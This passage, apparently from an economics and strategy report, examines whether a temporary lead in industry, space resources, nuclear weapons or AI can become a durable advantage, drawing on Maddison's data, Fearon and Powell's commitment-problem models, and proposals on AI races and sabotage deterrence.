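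Hanson's remaining cause is interdependence. A group that relies on its neighbours for food, materials and customers can't easily displace them. In *Britain Was Too Small*, he quoted a model of the British economy published in the *American Economic Review*. British incomes per person rose by 45% between the 1760s and the 1850s. In the model, they would have risen by only 5% if a victorious France had cut Britain off from the markets of Europe, Africa and Asia. The Americas mattered much less, because Britain could have bought cotton, sugar, corn and timber elsewhere.

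Hanson inferred that the real unit of the Industrial Revolution was Western Europe, and that Britain gained little compared with its neighbours. Maddison's figures do not support the second inference. Between 1700 and 1870, British output grew by a factor of 2.5 relative to the rest of Western Europe's, while Western Europe's output grew by a factor of only 1.8 relative to the rest of the world's. Britain pulled ahead of its trading partners for more than a century, even though it needed them.

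Britain's neighbours later won most of this back. By 2001, Britain's output relative to the rest of Western Europe's was only about 25% higher than in 1700. Interdependence may therefore limit a lead's duration more than its size.

### How far the pattern can be trusted

Hanson predicted only moderate inequality in the next transition, and nothing like an AI in a basement taking over the world, because the gains had shrunk across four past transitions, which produced animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Four gains of different sizes in random order would shrink at every step one time in 24, so the pattern is suggestive. But Hanson noticed it before he looked for explanations, and only the two most recent cases have reasonably good data.

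If farmers replaced 70–100% of foragers' ancestry in most of Europe, as the DNA evidence suggests, their gain was close to that of the early humans who displaced earlier waves of migrants. Most of the decline in first movers' gains would then have come between farming and industry.

That step looks very different if we measure output. Before industry, food supply limited both population and wealth, so the most populous countries were usually the largest economies. Transport Geography's *Share of the World's GDP, 1CE* notes that China and India together had about half of world GDP until the early nineteenth century, and that mechanisation then changed the relationship between population and output. A count of descendants is therefore a fair guide to economic gains in the farming era, but it misses most of those in the industrial era. Western Europe's share of world population was about the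 same in 1913 as in 1700, but its share of output had grown by half, and Britain's share of manufacturing had risen twelvefold at its peak.

The oldest cases have a similar problem. A reader of Hanson's first post objected that multicellular organisms dominate only the tiny fraction of life that people find interesting. The reader also pointed out that all known life probably descends from the first individual to use DNA, which would be a more complete takeover than any on Hanson's list.

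Hanson later described an opposite trend, in which inequality between groups at any one time has grown even though the gains from moving first have shrunk. In nature, groups twice as large, such as genera with twice as many species, are about a quarter as common. Among today's nations, cities and firms, groups twice as large are about half as common. If 200 groups followed the first pattern exactly, the largest would have about 4% of the total, compared with about 17% under the second.

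A first mover today may start with a much larger share of world output than first movers had in the past. Britain had about 3% when its industrial rise began, and roughly tripling its odds (its share divided by the rest of the world's) brought it to 9%. The United States has about 25%, and the same factor would bring it to about half. Even if each transition multiplies the first mover's odds by less than the one before, the first mover could still end up with a larger share.

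Other readers gave reasons why AI might not follow this pattern. One argued that people could easily copy farming and industrial techniques by studying them, whereas an AI company can keep its code on its own servers. So far this has protected leading companies for only a few months. The same reader noted that workers who lost their jobs to machines found other work in the industrial economy, but that AI could take over most of the economy and leave displaced workers with few other jobs. If so, income would depend mainly on who owned the machines.

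### Shares of power

Another reader objected that Hanson should have measured inequality in power rather than in genes or ideas. By that measure, Britain gained far more than its output suggests. In 1913 it had 2.5% of the world's people and 8.2% of world output, but its empire also included India, which had another 17% of the world's people.

Britain lost that power while its income per person kept growing. India became independent in 1947, and other colonies followed over the next two decades. British income per person grew by 0.9% a year between 1913 and 1950, when two world wars held it back, and by 2.4% a year between 1950 and 1973. Britain did not need to keep its empire to stay rich, whatever the empire had contributed to its wealth.

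Nuclear weapons have since weakened the connection between output and power. In the online comments on the Forethought essay, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noted that the American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either. Before nuclear weapons, he argued, a state's ability to resist coercion depended heavily on the size of its economy. Davidson conceded that the essay had overlooked this, but replied that a country with such a large economic lead would also gain a large technological lead, and might eventually be able to destroy its rivals' nuclear forces before they could retaliate.

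## Claiming land and space while ahead

Britain lost its industrial lead more than a century ago and most of its empire in the decades after 1945. But the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which grew out of British colonies, still produced about a quarter of world output in 2001. Settlers took the land when they had better ships and weapons than the people living on it, and the settlers' descendants still hold it.

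A temporary lead lets a country, or some of its people, reach resources that nobody holds or that the holders cannot defend. The newcomers claim the resources and occupy or use them. They must then defend the claim, or persuade others to accept it, until it no longer depends on the lead. The process can fail at any step, and the gain can also pass to someone other than the country that made the claim.

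### Countries that Europeans settled

Maddison's estimates for the four countries together start before European settlement.

| | 1500 | 1700 | 1820 | 1913 | 1950 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population, millions | 2.8 | 1.8 | 11 | 111 | 177 | 340 |
| Share of world population | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 6.2% | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| Share of world GDP | 0.5% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 21% | 31% | 25% |

Almost all of the growth in output came after Britain had lost control of the largest colony. The United States won independence in 1783 and still had less than 2% of world output in 1820. Britain's own share was 2.9% in 1700 and 3.2% in 2001, so by this measure it kept almost none of the gain. Spain, which conquered much of the Americas before Britain had any colonies there, had about 1.8% of world output in 1500 and 1.7% in 2001.

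The emigrants' descendants did much better. In 2001, average income in the four countries was about a third higher than in Britain. British power had helped their ancestors take the land, but the descendants could keep it without that help because they lived on it, outnumbered everyone else and had their own governments and armies.

The original inhabitants lost most of what they had. By Maddison's estimates, the native population of what is now the United States fell from 2 million in 1500 to 750,000 in 1700 and 325,000 in 1820. Latin America's population halved between 1500 and 1600, from 17.5 million to 8.6 million. Many scholars think the population in 1500 was several times larger than he estimated, which would make the losses larger too. European diseases caused many of the deaths, so the conquest owed less to technology than the outcome might suggest. The American government now holds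 less than 3% of the country's land in trust for Native Americans.

Not everyone who arrived gained from the land. About 1.8 million of the 10 million people in the United States in 1820 were black, and most of them were slaves.

In *Post-1500 Population Flows and The Long-Run Determinants of Economic Growth and Inequality*, Putterman and Weil (2010) estimated what share of each country's population in 2000 descended from people who lived in each other country in 1500. Measures of how early a region developed, such as how long it had had organised states, predict a country's present GDP much better when they describe the places its people's ancestors came from than when they describe the country itself. The United States, for example, had no large states in 1500, but most of its people's ancestors lived in countries that did.

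This correlation fits the idea that the gains from settlement went to the settlers' descendants, but it cannot separate the effect of taking land from the effects of the skills and institutions settlers brought. Putterman and Weil also found that countries whose people have more varied histories of early development tend to be more unequal today. Groups from regions with long-established states are usually nearer the top. Settler countries as a whole may therefore have become rich while their original inhabitants' descendants stayed comparatively poor.

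### Colonies that Europeans ruled but did not settle

India had far more people than all the settler countries combined, but Britain kept no comparable holding there. By Maddison's count, about 168,000 British people lived in India in 1931, or one for every 2,000 Indians. They governed with the help of Indian soldiers, officials and taxpayers. When Britain could no longer rule India, in 1947, few British people were there to keep what it had held.

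A larger group of settlers can still lose its land. About a million Europeans lived in Algeria in the 1950s, roughly a tenth of the population, and some of their families had been there for a century. Most of them fled when Algeria became independent from France in 1962, and lost their land.

In South Africa, by contrast, the white minority gave up political control in 1994 and still owns most of the farmland that belongs to individuals. The new constitution protected existing property. White farmers in Zimbabwe also kept their farms after white rule ended in 1980, but from 2000 the government seized most of them. A minority can therefore keep its property after losing power, but if it can't defend that property, it depends on the new rulers to keep respecting it.

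### A fixed share of the Sun

States already claim almost all the habitable land on Earth, so no country could repeat the settlement of the Americas there. In the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, Davidson lists the high seas, patents and space as resources still open to claims. Patents usually expire after 20 years. Space matters most because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. With enough raw materials, an economy that captured all of the Sun's energy could produce about a billion times as much as one that captured only the energy that reaches the Earth.

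Davidson imagines a country that reaches 90% of world output because it is far ahead in technology. If it stays on Earth, it eventually reaches the limits of technology and other countries catch up. If it claims 90% of the solar system's resources before then, other countries can match its technology and still have only a tenth of the energy.

The argument also works for a country well past its peak. In the running example, the first mover's share of world output rises from 25% to 71%, then falls to 47% after five years as the others catch up. Suppose countries divide the Sun's energy at that point in proportion to their output, and output later depends only on energy. The country then has 47% of the energy in space. Its share of production on Earth may keep falling to 25%, but this lowers its share of total output by only about 0.00000002 percentage points. It therefore keeps almost twice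 its original share of total output, even though it no longer leads in anything.

The country's share depends heavily on when the energy is divided. Dividing it at the peak would give the country 71%, while dividing it ten years later would give it 35%. The other countries would therefore gain by delaying any division until they had caught up.

### What the law allows

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major space powers have joined, bars states from making any part of space their territory, even by occupying it. A government that claimed 47% of the solar system as its property would break the treaty, but any member can leave with a year's notice.

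The law is much less clear about companies. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) notes that it is unsettled which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty, and that the United States takes a very permissive view of them. American law lets companies own what they mine from asteroids. In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Jordan Stone, who studies space governance, argues that anyone could legally build a Dyson swarm, a vast set of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. This would require mining asteroids, building collectors and gathering sunlight. Space agencies have already brought back asteroid material and treated it as their own, and NASA's Parker Solar Probe runs on sunlight it collects close to the Sun.

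These precedents only weakly support a project on that scale. Other countries had little reason to object to such small samples, since plenty of asteroid material was left, but they would have a very good reason to object to a company taking most of the Sun's light.

Early use of orbit can turn into a lasting position without any claim to territory. Takshashila Institution's *Orbital Entrenchment* (2025) argues that operators of very large satellite networks are filling low Earth orbit, and that their scale and the regulations around them make it harder for latecomers to enter. Phenomenal World (2026) traces the advantages of today's private operators to the United States' early dominance in satellites during the Cold War. As with the settler colonies, much of the benefit of a state's lead went to private parties. But satellites wear out, so an operator must keep replacing them to hold its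 place.

### Claiming by building

A country that cannot get legal title to the Sun's energy would have to claim it by using it. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated in *Eternity in six hours* how long this might take. Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and turn the material into more solar collectors, which orbit the Sun and beam energy back to the mines. Each batch takes five years to build and place. The growing energy supply speeds up the mining, and the machines use up the planet in 31 years, with most of the mining in the last four.

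A country that had 47% of world output when building began might end up with a smaller share of the collectors. If only finished collectors count, and other countries keep catching up at the same rate as before, its share would be back to about 25% after 31 years. To keep 47%, it would have to build as fast as the others throughout, or get them to respect its claim to sunlight it was not yet using.

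States have recognised claims like this before. In 1803 the United States bought France's claim to land west of the Mississippi, which roughly doubled the country's size. Few Americans lived there, and Native Americans held most of it. The purchase kept European rivals out during the decades it took American settlers to arrive.

### Could the first builder take nearly everything?

So far each country's share of space has been no larger than its share of output. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the solar system. He suspects other countries would resist, since they could see that losing space would leave them powerless. They might accept the loss if the leader could credibly promise to respect their sovereignty.

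Stone argues that a small head start might be enough. In a version of the Mercury plan, machines mine 99% of the material in the last four years, so the project grows about a hundredfold in that time, or about threefold each year. If two countries grow this fast and build until they run out of material, starting a year earlier triples a country's number of collectors relative to its rival's.

A one-year head start raises a country's share from 47% to about 74%, and a two-year head start raises it to 90%. If the project grew faster, shorter head starts would matter too. Stone thinks that after AGI, machines might make each collector in days or weeks rather than five years.

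Catching up would also quickly become expensive. Stone estimates that a rival who started four years after a $500 million project would need to invest $40 billion to catch up. A large government could afford that, but might not be able to build and launch so much equipment in time.

Rivals probably wouldn't give anyone a head start this long. A commenter on the post argued that every country with the technology would race to use it, because waiting a year would be like the United States choosing not to grow its economy for a century. Stone replied that a weaker country might get ahead by investing much more than its rivals were willing to, or by hiding its work. For example, an asteroid mining company could pass off its solar collectors as a power supply for its mines. Stone gives only a 20% chance that anyone could hide such a project, and not for long. Another commenter pointed out that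 developing the technology might take a research effort larger than the Apollo programme, and that nobody could keep such an effort secret.

Rivals might still start at different times because they didn't all get the technology at once. If the lag were three months, as it has recently been between some leading AI models, the country's share would rise only from 47% to about 54%. The lag would probably be longer for mines and factories in space than for software.

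Davidson, commenting on the same post, was not sure that space added much to the first mover's advantage. Earth might have room for so much growth that a leader could outgrow everyone else before leaving it. Claims in space would then mainly protect a share the leader had already won.

Sunlight is also harder to hold than land, because a rival can place collectors closer to the Sun and shade the older ones. Stone expects this to start a race towards the Sun, which would end where the heat became too great for the equipment. The country with the best collectors might win even if it started late. A large swarm would therefore be secure only if its owner could keep others out of the orbits inside it, or if everyone agreed not to block one another's light.

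### Keeping rivals on the ground

The first country to build an industry in space might try to stop others from following. Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter introduced a November 2026 podcast in which Parrack and Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service. If the number of machines each country first put in space were proportional to its launch capacity, the rest of the world would start with about a hundredth as many as the United States. If those numbers tripled every year, the rest of the world would be four years behind.

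But launches matter less once machines can build more machines from material already in space. A country with 1% of launch capacity could still send up a small first factory, and might overtake a larger industry if its machines copied themselves faster. To rule this out, the leader would have to stop all its rivals' launches. The podcast also covers how rivals might respond, including jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the means to lock rivals out of space but not to use them.

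Filling the orbits around Earth with debris would be another way to block launches. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) estimates that today's debris would destroy only about one in 2 million spacecraft leaving Earth orbit, because they pass through the crowded region in minutes. Even after a severe chain reaction of accidental collisions, about 78% of launches might succeed. Someone trying to stop launches would need roughly a million tons of debris, in the most dangerous sizes and orbits, compared with the 15,000 tons of human-made objects in orbit now.

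Shielding could let rockets through the debris even then. The smallest fragments also fall back to Earth within days or months, so the leader would have to keep replacing them. It couldn't put thousands of tons into orbit quickly or secretly. Debris might delay rivals, but it would be a poor way to exclude them permanently.

### Can latecomers overtake early probes?

Beyond the solar system, arriving first may matter more than having a large share of the Sun's energy. Armstrong and Sandberg design a probe that carries a 30-gram self-copying machine and a rocket used only to slow down at the destination. At 99% of the speed of light, such probes could reach about 4 billion galaxies. Launching enough probes for all of them would take 2.3 hours of a complete Dyson swarm's output. A country with 1% of the swarm could do the same in about ten days. Its share of the galaxies would therefore depend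 on how soon its probes arrived and whether they could keep others out, and hardly at all on its share of the Sun's energy.

A later probe can overtake an earlier one if it travels faster. The table shows how far the first mover's probes would get before a rival's probes, launched a century later at 99% of the speed of light, passed them. The numbers of galaxies are from Armstrong and Sandberg. The distances are calculated from the speeds, and are short enough that the expansion of the universe barely affects them.

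| Speed of the first probes | Galaxies they could reach | Distance at which later probes pass them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 116 million | about 100 light years |
| 80% of light speed | 762 million | about 420 light years |
| 99% of light speed | 4.1 billion | never |

The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a first mover with slow probes would win only the nearest stars. Even probes at 99% of light speed might be too slow to secure other galaxies. A rival's probes at 99.9%, launched a century later, would pass them after about 11,000 light years. By the paper's rocket equation, each faster probe would need a launch mass of about 24 kg rather than 3.2 kg, a small increase for a country with a Dyson swarm. Dust might make such speeds impractical, because collisions are more destructive at higher speeds.

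Until probes approach the fastest practical speed, the first mover can hold on to distant galaxies only by staying ahead in technology or by sending new probes that overtake its old ones. Once everyone's probes travel at that speed, nobody can overtake, and a first mover with a century's head start arrives everywhere a century earlier.

Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a dominant group might send probes everywhere just to stop others from settling, even if it had no use for the galaxies itself. The founders might not keep control of such distant holdings, because a message to another large galaxy takes millions of years and settlers may come to want their own governments, as British colonists eventually did. Armstrong and Sandberg think this kind of drift is less likely among probes, since those reaching nearly every star would be only two or three generations of copying away from the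 original launch.

### Holding a claim without being ahead

The share a country needs to defend its holdings depends on how much less defence takes in resources than attack. Stone guesses that in a war between stars with complete Dyson swarms, the defender would need about a fifth as much energy as the attacker, and perhaps only a twentieth. The attacker must send weapons across light years at targets that may have moved, while the defender can see many of the weapons coming and repair the damage with nearby material.

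If defence needs a fifth as much energy as attack, a country with a sixth of the world's energy could withstand an attack by everyone else combined. If it needs a twentieth, about 5% would be enough. If attack and defence need the same amount, a country would need half. The first mover in the running example, with 47%, could then lose everything to an alliance of all the others.

Stone's ratios are guesses, and they apply to settled stars. Stone expects attackers to have the advantage in fights between spacecraft, so a newly arrived first mover would be vulnerable for perhaps 20 years, until it had built a basic swarm. Distance would also protect countries much less within the solar system, where sunlight reaches the Earth in about eight minutes. If defence there were difficult, a country that had lost its lead could keep 47% of the Sun's energy only if the others continued to recognise its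 claim, much as white farmers in South Africa depend on a government they no longer control. If defence were easy, it could keep its share without their consent. Either way, it would not have to stay richer or more advanced than its rivals, as long as it could match them in the weapons and machines needed to hold what it had.

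## Rules and bargains made while ahead

A first mover that can't defend everything it holds has a reason to bargain early, while it can still get good terms. Britain and France each produce about 3% of world output, yet either can veto UN Security Council resolutions. They gained this right in 1945, when both still had large empires, and have kept it because nobody can amend the UN Charter without their consent. A country can therefore use a strong position to secure a lasting rule, as well as land or energy, though the rule has value only while others follow it.

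### Accepting limits in return for lasting rules

Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2000) examines what leading states did after the great wars that ended in 1648, 1713, 1815, 1919 and 1945. The winner of such a war suddenly has far more power than anyone else. It can dominate the other states, abandon them to their disputes, or try to build an order that they will accept. Weaker states fear domination and abandonment. To reassure them, the winner can join institutions that limit what it may do, and in return the others commit to arrangements that suit it. The winner takes less than it could at its peak, but the order may keep favouring it after its power has declined.

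Ikenberry argues that a larger lead makes this bargain easier, because the leader can afford to give up more in the short term and the others have more to fear without a deal. He also thinks that democracies can bind themselves more convincingly than other states. The United States met both conditions after 1945. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the founding of the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and NATO, and signed a security treaty with Japan. It tried to bind the other states while keeping as much freedom of action as possible, but it still accepted some limits.

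By Maddison's figures, the American share of world output fell from 27% in 1950 to 21% in 2001. The institutions outlasted both that decline and the Soviet Union, and some of them directly preserved American power. The United States had about a third of the votes in the IMF at first and has about a sixth now, but the most important decisions need 85% of the votes, so it can still block them by itself.

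Ikenberry regards it as a puzzle why weaker states would sign a deal with a leader they expect to decline, since they might get a fairer one by waiting. Waiting was hardly possible for Western Europe in 1945 because it needed American money and protection immediately. A leader's rivals might be less willing to sign if they were less desperate.

Other scholars doubt that the institutions did much. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whose argument India's World summarises, thinks the institutions resulted from a political settlement between the United States and the Soviet Union. In a talk summarised by NSI, a research company, the political scientist Charles Glaser finds "crippling logical flaws" in the idea that institutions bind states. One difficulty is that a state powerful enough to frighten its allies can usually leave the institutions. Ikenberry returned to his argument in *Reflections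 on After Victory* (2019), after the Iraq War, China's rise and what he calls the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the order. The assault he describes came from the country that had built the order, so a leader's promises may last no longer than those of other states.

### Turning a temporary threat into law

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson study a similar problem within countries. They distinguish de facto power, which a group has because it can fight, strike, riot or pay, from de jure power, which the law gives it. A group's de facto power may last only a few months, so it has reason to demand a change in the law while it lasts.

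They explain the spread of voting rights this way. Poor citizens can threaten a revolution only occasionally, for example during a recession. The rich can offer them money, but have no reason to keep paying once the danger has passed. The poor therefore demand the vote, which lets them influence taxes even when they can't threaten a revolution.

Suppose that a revolution would permanently give the poor an extra 20% of national income, but that they can threaten one only one year in ten. Even if the rich, who have half the national income, handed over all of it in each of those years, the poor would gain an average of only 5% of national income a year. If they were patient, they would prefer to revolt. If having the vote brought them 20% every year, it would be worth as much to them as the revolution, and everyone would avoid the fighting.

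The law can also fail to hold. After the American Civil War, with federal troops occupying the South, former slaves won the right to vote. White landowners kept their estates and much of their local influence. After the troops left, white Southerners used violence, poll taxes and literacy tests to stop most black people from voting. Acemoglu and Robinson cite the South as a case where de facto power cancelled a change in de jure power. The right remained in the Constitution but took effect across the South only after 1965, when the federal government enforced it again.

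### Why a rising rival's promise may fail

Countries have no common government to enforce their bargains. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that because war destroys lives and wealth, there should always be some division that both sides prefer to fighting. But if one side is about to become stronger relative to the other, it will want to renegotiate later, and both sides know this. The declining state may then attack, even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept". Political scientists call this a commitment problem. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that the same mechanism explains the coups and political transitions in Acemoglu and Robinson's work, as well as some long civil wars.

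Suppose a leader has a 70% chance of winning a war today, but only a 30% chance once its rival has grown. The war destroys 20% of the total, and the winner takes the rest. Fighting now is therefore worth 56% of the total to the leader (70% of the remaining 80%). If the leader waits, the rival could expect the same 56% from fighting later, so it would accept no less in a bargain, whatever it had promised. The leader could then keep at most 44%, so it attacks now.

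A permanent split of 65% for the leader and 35% for the rival would be better for both sides than a war now, which is worth only 24% to the rival. The rival would promise such a split, but the leader has no reason to believe the promise.

The table shows how the result depends on the cost of war. It assumes both sides are patient, so what happens before the power shift hardly matters.

| Share the war destroys | Leader's expected share from fighting now | Most the leader can keep by waiting | Result |
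|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 37% | War |
| 20% | 56% | 44% | War |
| 28.6% | 50% | 50% | Leader is indifferent |
| 40% | 42% | 58% | A deal can hold |
| 60% | 28% | 72% | A deal can hold |

Under Powell's condition, patient states fight if the shift in power, multiplied by the fraction that survives a war, is larger than the fraction the war destroys. With a shift of 40 percentage points, they fight if the war would destroy less than 28.6%.

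The third column shows the best case for the leader, in which it still makes the offers after becoming weaker. In Fearon's version, the rising state makes the demands, so the leader would keep only what it could expect from fighting at a 30% chance of winning. If war destroyed 40% of what was at stake, that would be 18%, and the leader would still prefer to fight now for an expected 42%. So even the prospect of a costly war may not be enough to make a deal hold.

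The leader has more reason to keep the peace when the shift in power is further away. Suppose war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, the leader can take all of it each year until the shift, and it values each year about 5% less than the year before. If the shift is more than about five years away, the leader prefers peace, because what it gains before the shift makes up for getting less afterward.

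The rising state can also limit its own strength. Fearon points to the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let others make matching gains so that they had less reason to attack it. In the example with a 20% cost of war, a deal becomes possible if the rising rival stops growing when its chance of winning reaches 55%. It would give up some future strength but avoid a war it would probably lose.

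Alternatively, the rival could hand over something that the leader could defend even when weak. But such things are often sources of power themselves, so the leader could use them to extract further concessions. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded from Finland some small islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war.

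Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but once it was stronger it would have been tempted to break the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany much more willing to risk war but did not cause the First World War by itself. The United States, by contrast, overtook Britain without a war. The change took decades, a war would have been ruinous for both countries' trade, and Britain conceded several disputes in the Americas around 1900.

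### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, yet it could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union. Communist governments took full control of Eastern Europe in these years, and in 1948 Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin.

American leaders first tried to negotiate. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented their plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with uranium mines, and would inspect every country. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working.

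The Soviet Union wanted all bombs banned and destroyed first, with detailed controls to follow, which would have left the United States relying on a promise of later inspections. Under the American plan, put forward by Baruch, the Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Each side was asking the other to take the larger risk. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet agreement.

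Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the atomic programme of any country that was not a firm ally. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Those who favoured attacking argued that the Soviet Union would soon have its own bombs, and that war would then be far more dangerous.

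But the United States might not have won quickly even with its monopoly. It had only about 13 bombs in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949 an American military study estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%. The attack would not by itself force a surrender, and Soviet troops could still advance into Western Europe. In terms of the numerical example, the leader's chance of taking everything was lower than its lead in weapons suggested, and its losses from a war would have been high.

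American leaders also thought they had more time, since intelligence analysts considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Many leaders believed a surprise attack would be wrong and that the American public would not accept one. In April 1950 the government strategy paper NSC-68 rejected preventive war on military and moral grounds. Later that year President Truman called such wars a weapon of dictators.

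The United States still secured a great deal in the 1940s, but the bomb explains at most part of it. Governments agreed to found the IMF and the World Bank in July 1944 and signed the UN Charter in June 1945, before the first atomic test. American wealth and the victory over Germany and Japan explain these gains better. The bomb probably mattered more for NATO, which the United States founded with 11 other countries in April 1949. Its European members faced a much larger Soviet army and counted on American bombs to deter it. NATO still exists, although the American monopoly on the bomb ended less than five months after the alliance was founded.

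The nuclear powers eventually wrote their early start into law. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, only states that had tested a weapon before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. That gives the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China a legal status that no latecomer can obtain. The treaty has not prevented India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from having nuclear weapons too.

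### Could a lead in AI become durable?

In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* for stronger limits on selling AI chips to China. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to require millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get the chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. He was unsure whether this would last, but he thought it possible that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help make better AI.

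The mechanism is the self-improvement that produced most of the extreme gaps in RAND's simulations, and it requires no agreement with anyone. Amodei didn't expect equality to be stable either. He thought that if the US and China had equally good AI, China might put more of its talent and money into military uses and take the lead.

The best Chinese models have stayed only months behind since then, so a chip shortage may limit the quality of China's models less than the amount of AI it can use. The durable advantage Amodei had in mind would then have to come mainly from running more AI systems.

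Amodei's earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, is closer to Ikenberry's bargain. In it, a coalition of democracies uses AI to gain military superiority and offers other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. Mateusz observes that most people who want the United States to race for a decisive advantage do not say what it should do with a lesser one, and that Amodei is a partial exception. A lesser lead might improve the country's negotiating position without letting it dictate the terms.

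Other countries would also have to believe that the coalition would keep sharing the benefits once it no longer needed their support. A coalition that grew steadily stronger would have the same difficulty making this promise credible as the rising state in Fearon's model.

### Rivals who strike first

In 1945 the United States was ahead and expected its advantage to shrink. If AI instead makes a lead grow, the state that is behind is in relative decline, which gives it the reason to attack early. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument about preventive war to this case and finds a significant risk of war as one state approaches superintelligence.

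Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any attempt at an AI monopoly. The rivals might begin with spying, then secretly tamper with a model's training, then attack the cooling or power supply of its data centres, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Each superpower would know that the others could do this, so none would try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

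A follower would not start a nuclear war to avoid falling somewhat behind, because the war would destroy more than the follower could hope to save. But it might well sabotage a data centre, which is much less destructive than war. By Powell's condition, a peaceful deal is harder to sustain when a less destructive way of using force is available.

But sabotage may only delay the leader, which can repair its data centres and start again. The follower also has to know which project threatens it and when to act, which would be difficult if the leader advanced in many small steps. The leader might retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rivals reduce these dangers by agreeing in advance which actions count as escalation, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. They think a leader could not simply protect itself, because putting a large data centre deep underground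 might take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and rivals could attack it during construction.

States usually justify racing to superintelligence on the grounds that the first to have it could overpower all the others. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that this is also a reason not to race, because it would give the other states a strong motive to attack before the system was finished. The leader could avoid an attack only if its rivals did not understand the danger, if it could hide the project, or if its rivals thought they might win the race themselves. But rivals who did not understand the danger would not be racing, a project of that size would be hard to hide, and a close race would leave no time for safety. Spying may let some rivals keep up, but those who cannot steal the leader's work have more reason to attack.

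Katzke and Futerman model the choice as a "trust dilemma". Each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will do the same. The result depends on the assumption that winning alone is worth far less than mutual restraint. If a government thought that winning was worth 12 points, it would race whatever it expected the other to do.

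Their paper also contains a less hopeful example. Suppose the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of superintelligence if it develops it, and a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence if the United States holds back. If it considers these two outcomes equally bad, it races, even though it expects China to hold back. It would hold back too if inspections reduced the chance of Chinese development to below 10%.

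Even if the leading country succeeds, its citizens might not keep the gain. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI system able to defeat foreign armies would also give the few people who controlled it enormous power at home. That power, which Acemoglu and Robinson would call de facto power, could override everyone else's legal rights.

### The precedent of excluding others

A bloc that uses its lead to exclude everyone else may also endanger its own members. In Davidson's example of 100 people, a bloc of 51 might never form, because its members could foresee that a majority within the bloc might exclude the rest next.

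If people foresee further splits, the bloc that excludes the others might be larger, but it could still form. Suppose everyone cares more about not being excluded than about having a larger share, and a group needs more than half of the total to exclude the rest. Two people with equal shares are safe from each other, but in a group of three, two could exclude the third. Four are safe because excluding one would take the other three, who would then be in danger. By the same reasoning, groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 are safe. A bloc of 51 would be unstable, but 64 of the 100 people could exclude the other 36 without fearing a further split.

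Real countries have unequal shares and can't reason so precisely. Davidson thinks a shared ideology and the power of a single country's government are the most convincing safeguards against a split. People might also accept the risk, as those who stage coups do, although a successful coup makes the next one more likely.

Davidson also suggests that the bloc's members might use AI to make binding promises never to split, for example by building systems that enforce the agreement and that no member can switch off. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a more modest tool, an AI inspector that could check whether a rival was keeping an agreement without revealing the rival's secrets. Inspection would not stop a strong country from breaking its word, but it would give the others earlier warning. If AI could enforce agreements between countries, a rising rival could make the promise that Fearon's rising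 state can't make, and a declining leader would have much less reason to attack.

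## What a share is worth if it is later lost

A first mover might secure no extra land or energy and no lasting rules in its favour, in which case its share of world output would fall back to where it started. Its gain would then depend on what it did with its extra output and on how much the world grew afterwards.

### Early control in a growing world

Suppose an actor controls 70% of world output for five years and 25% for the next ten. If world output stays constant, it controls 40% of the fifteen-year total, compared with 25% if it had not moved first.

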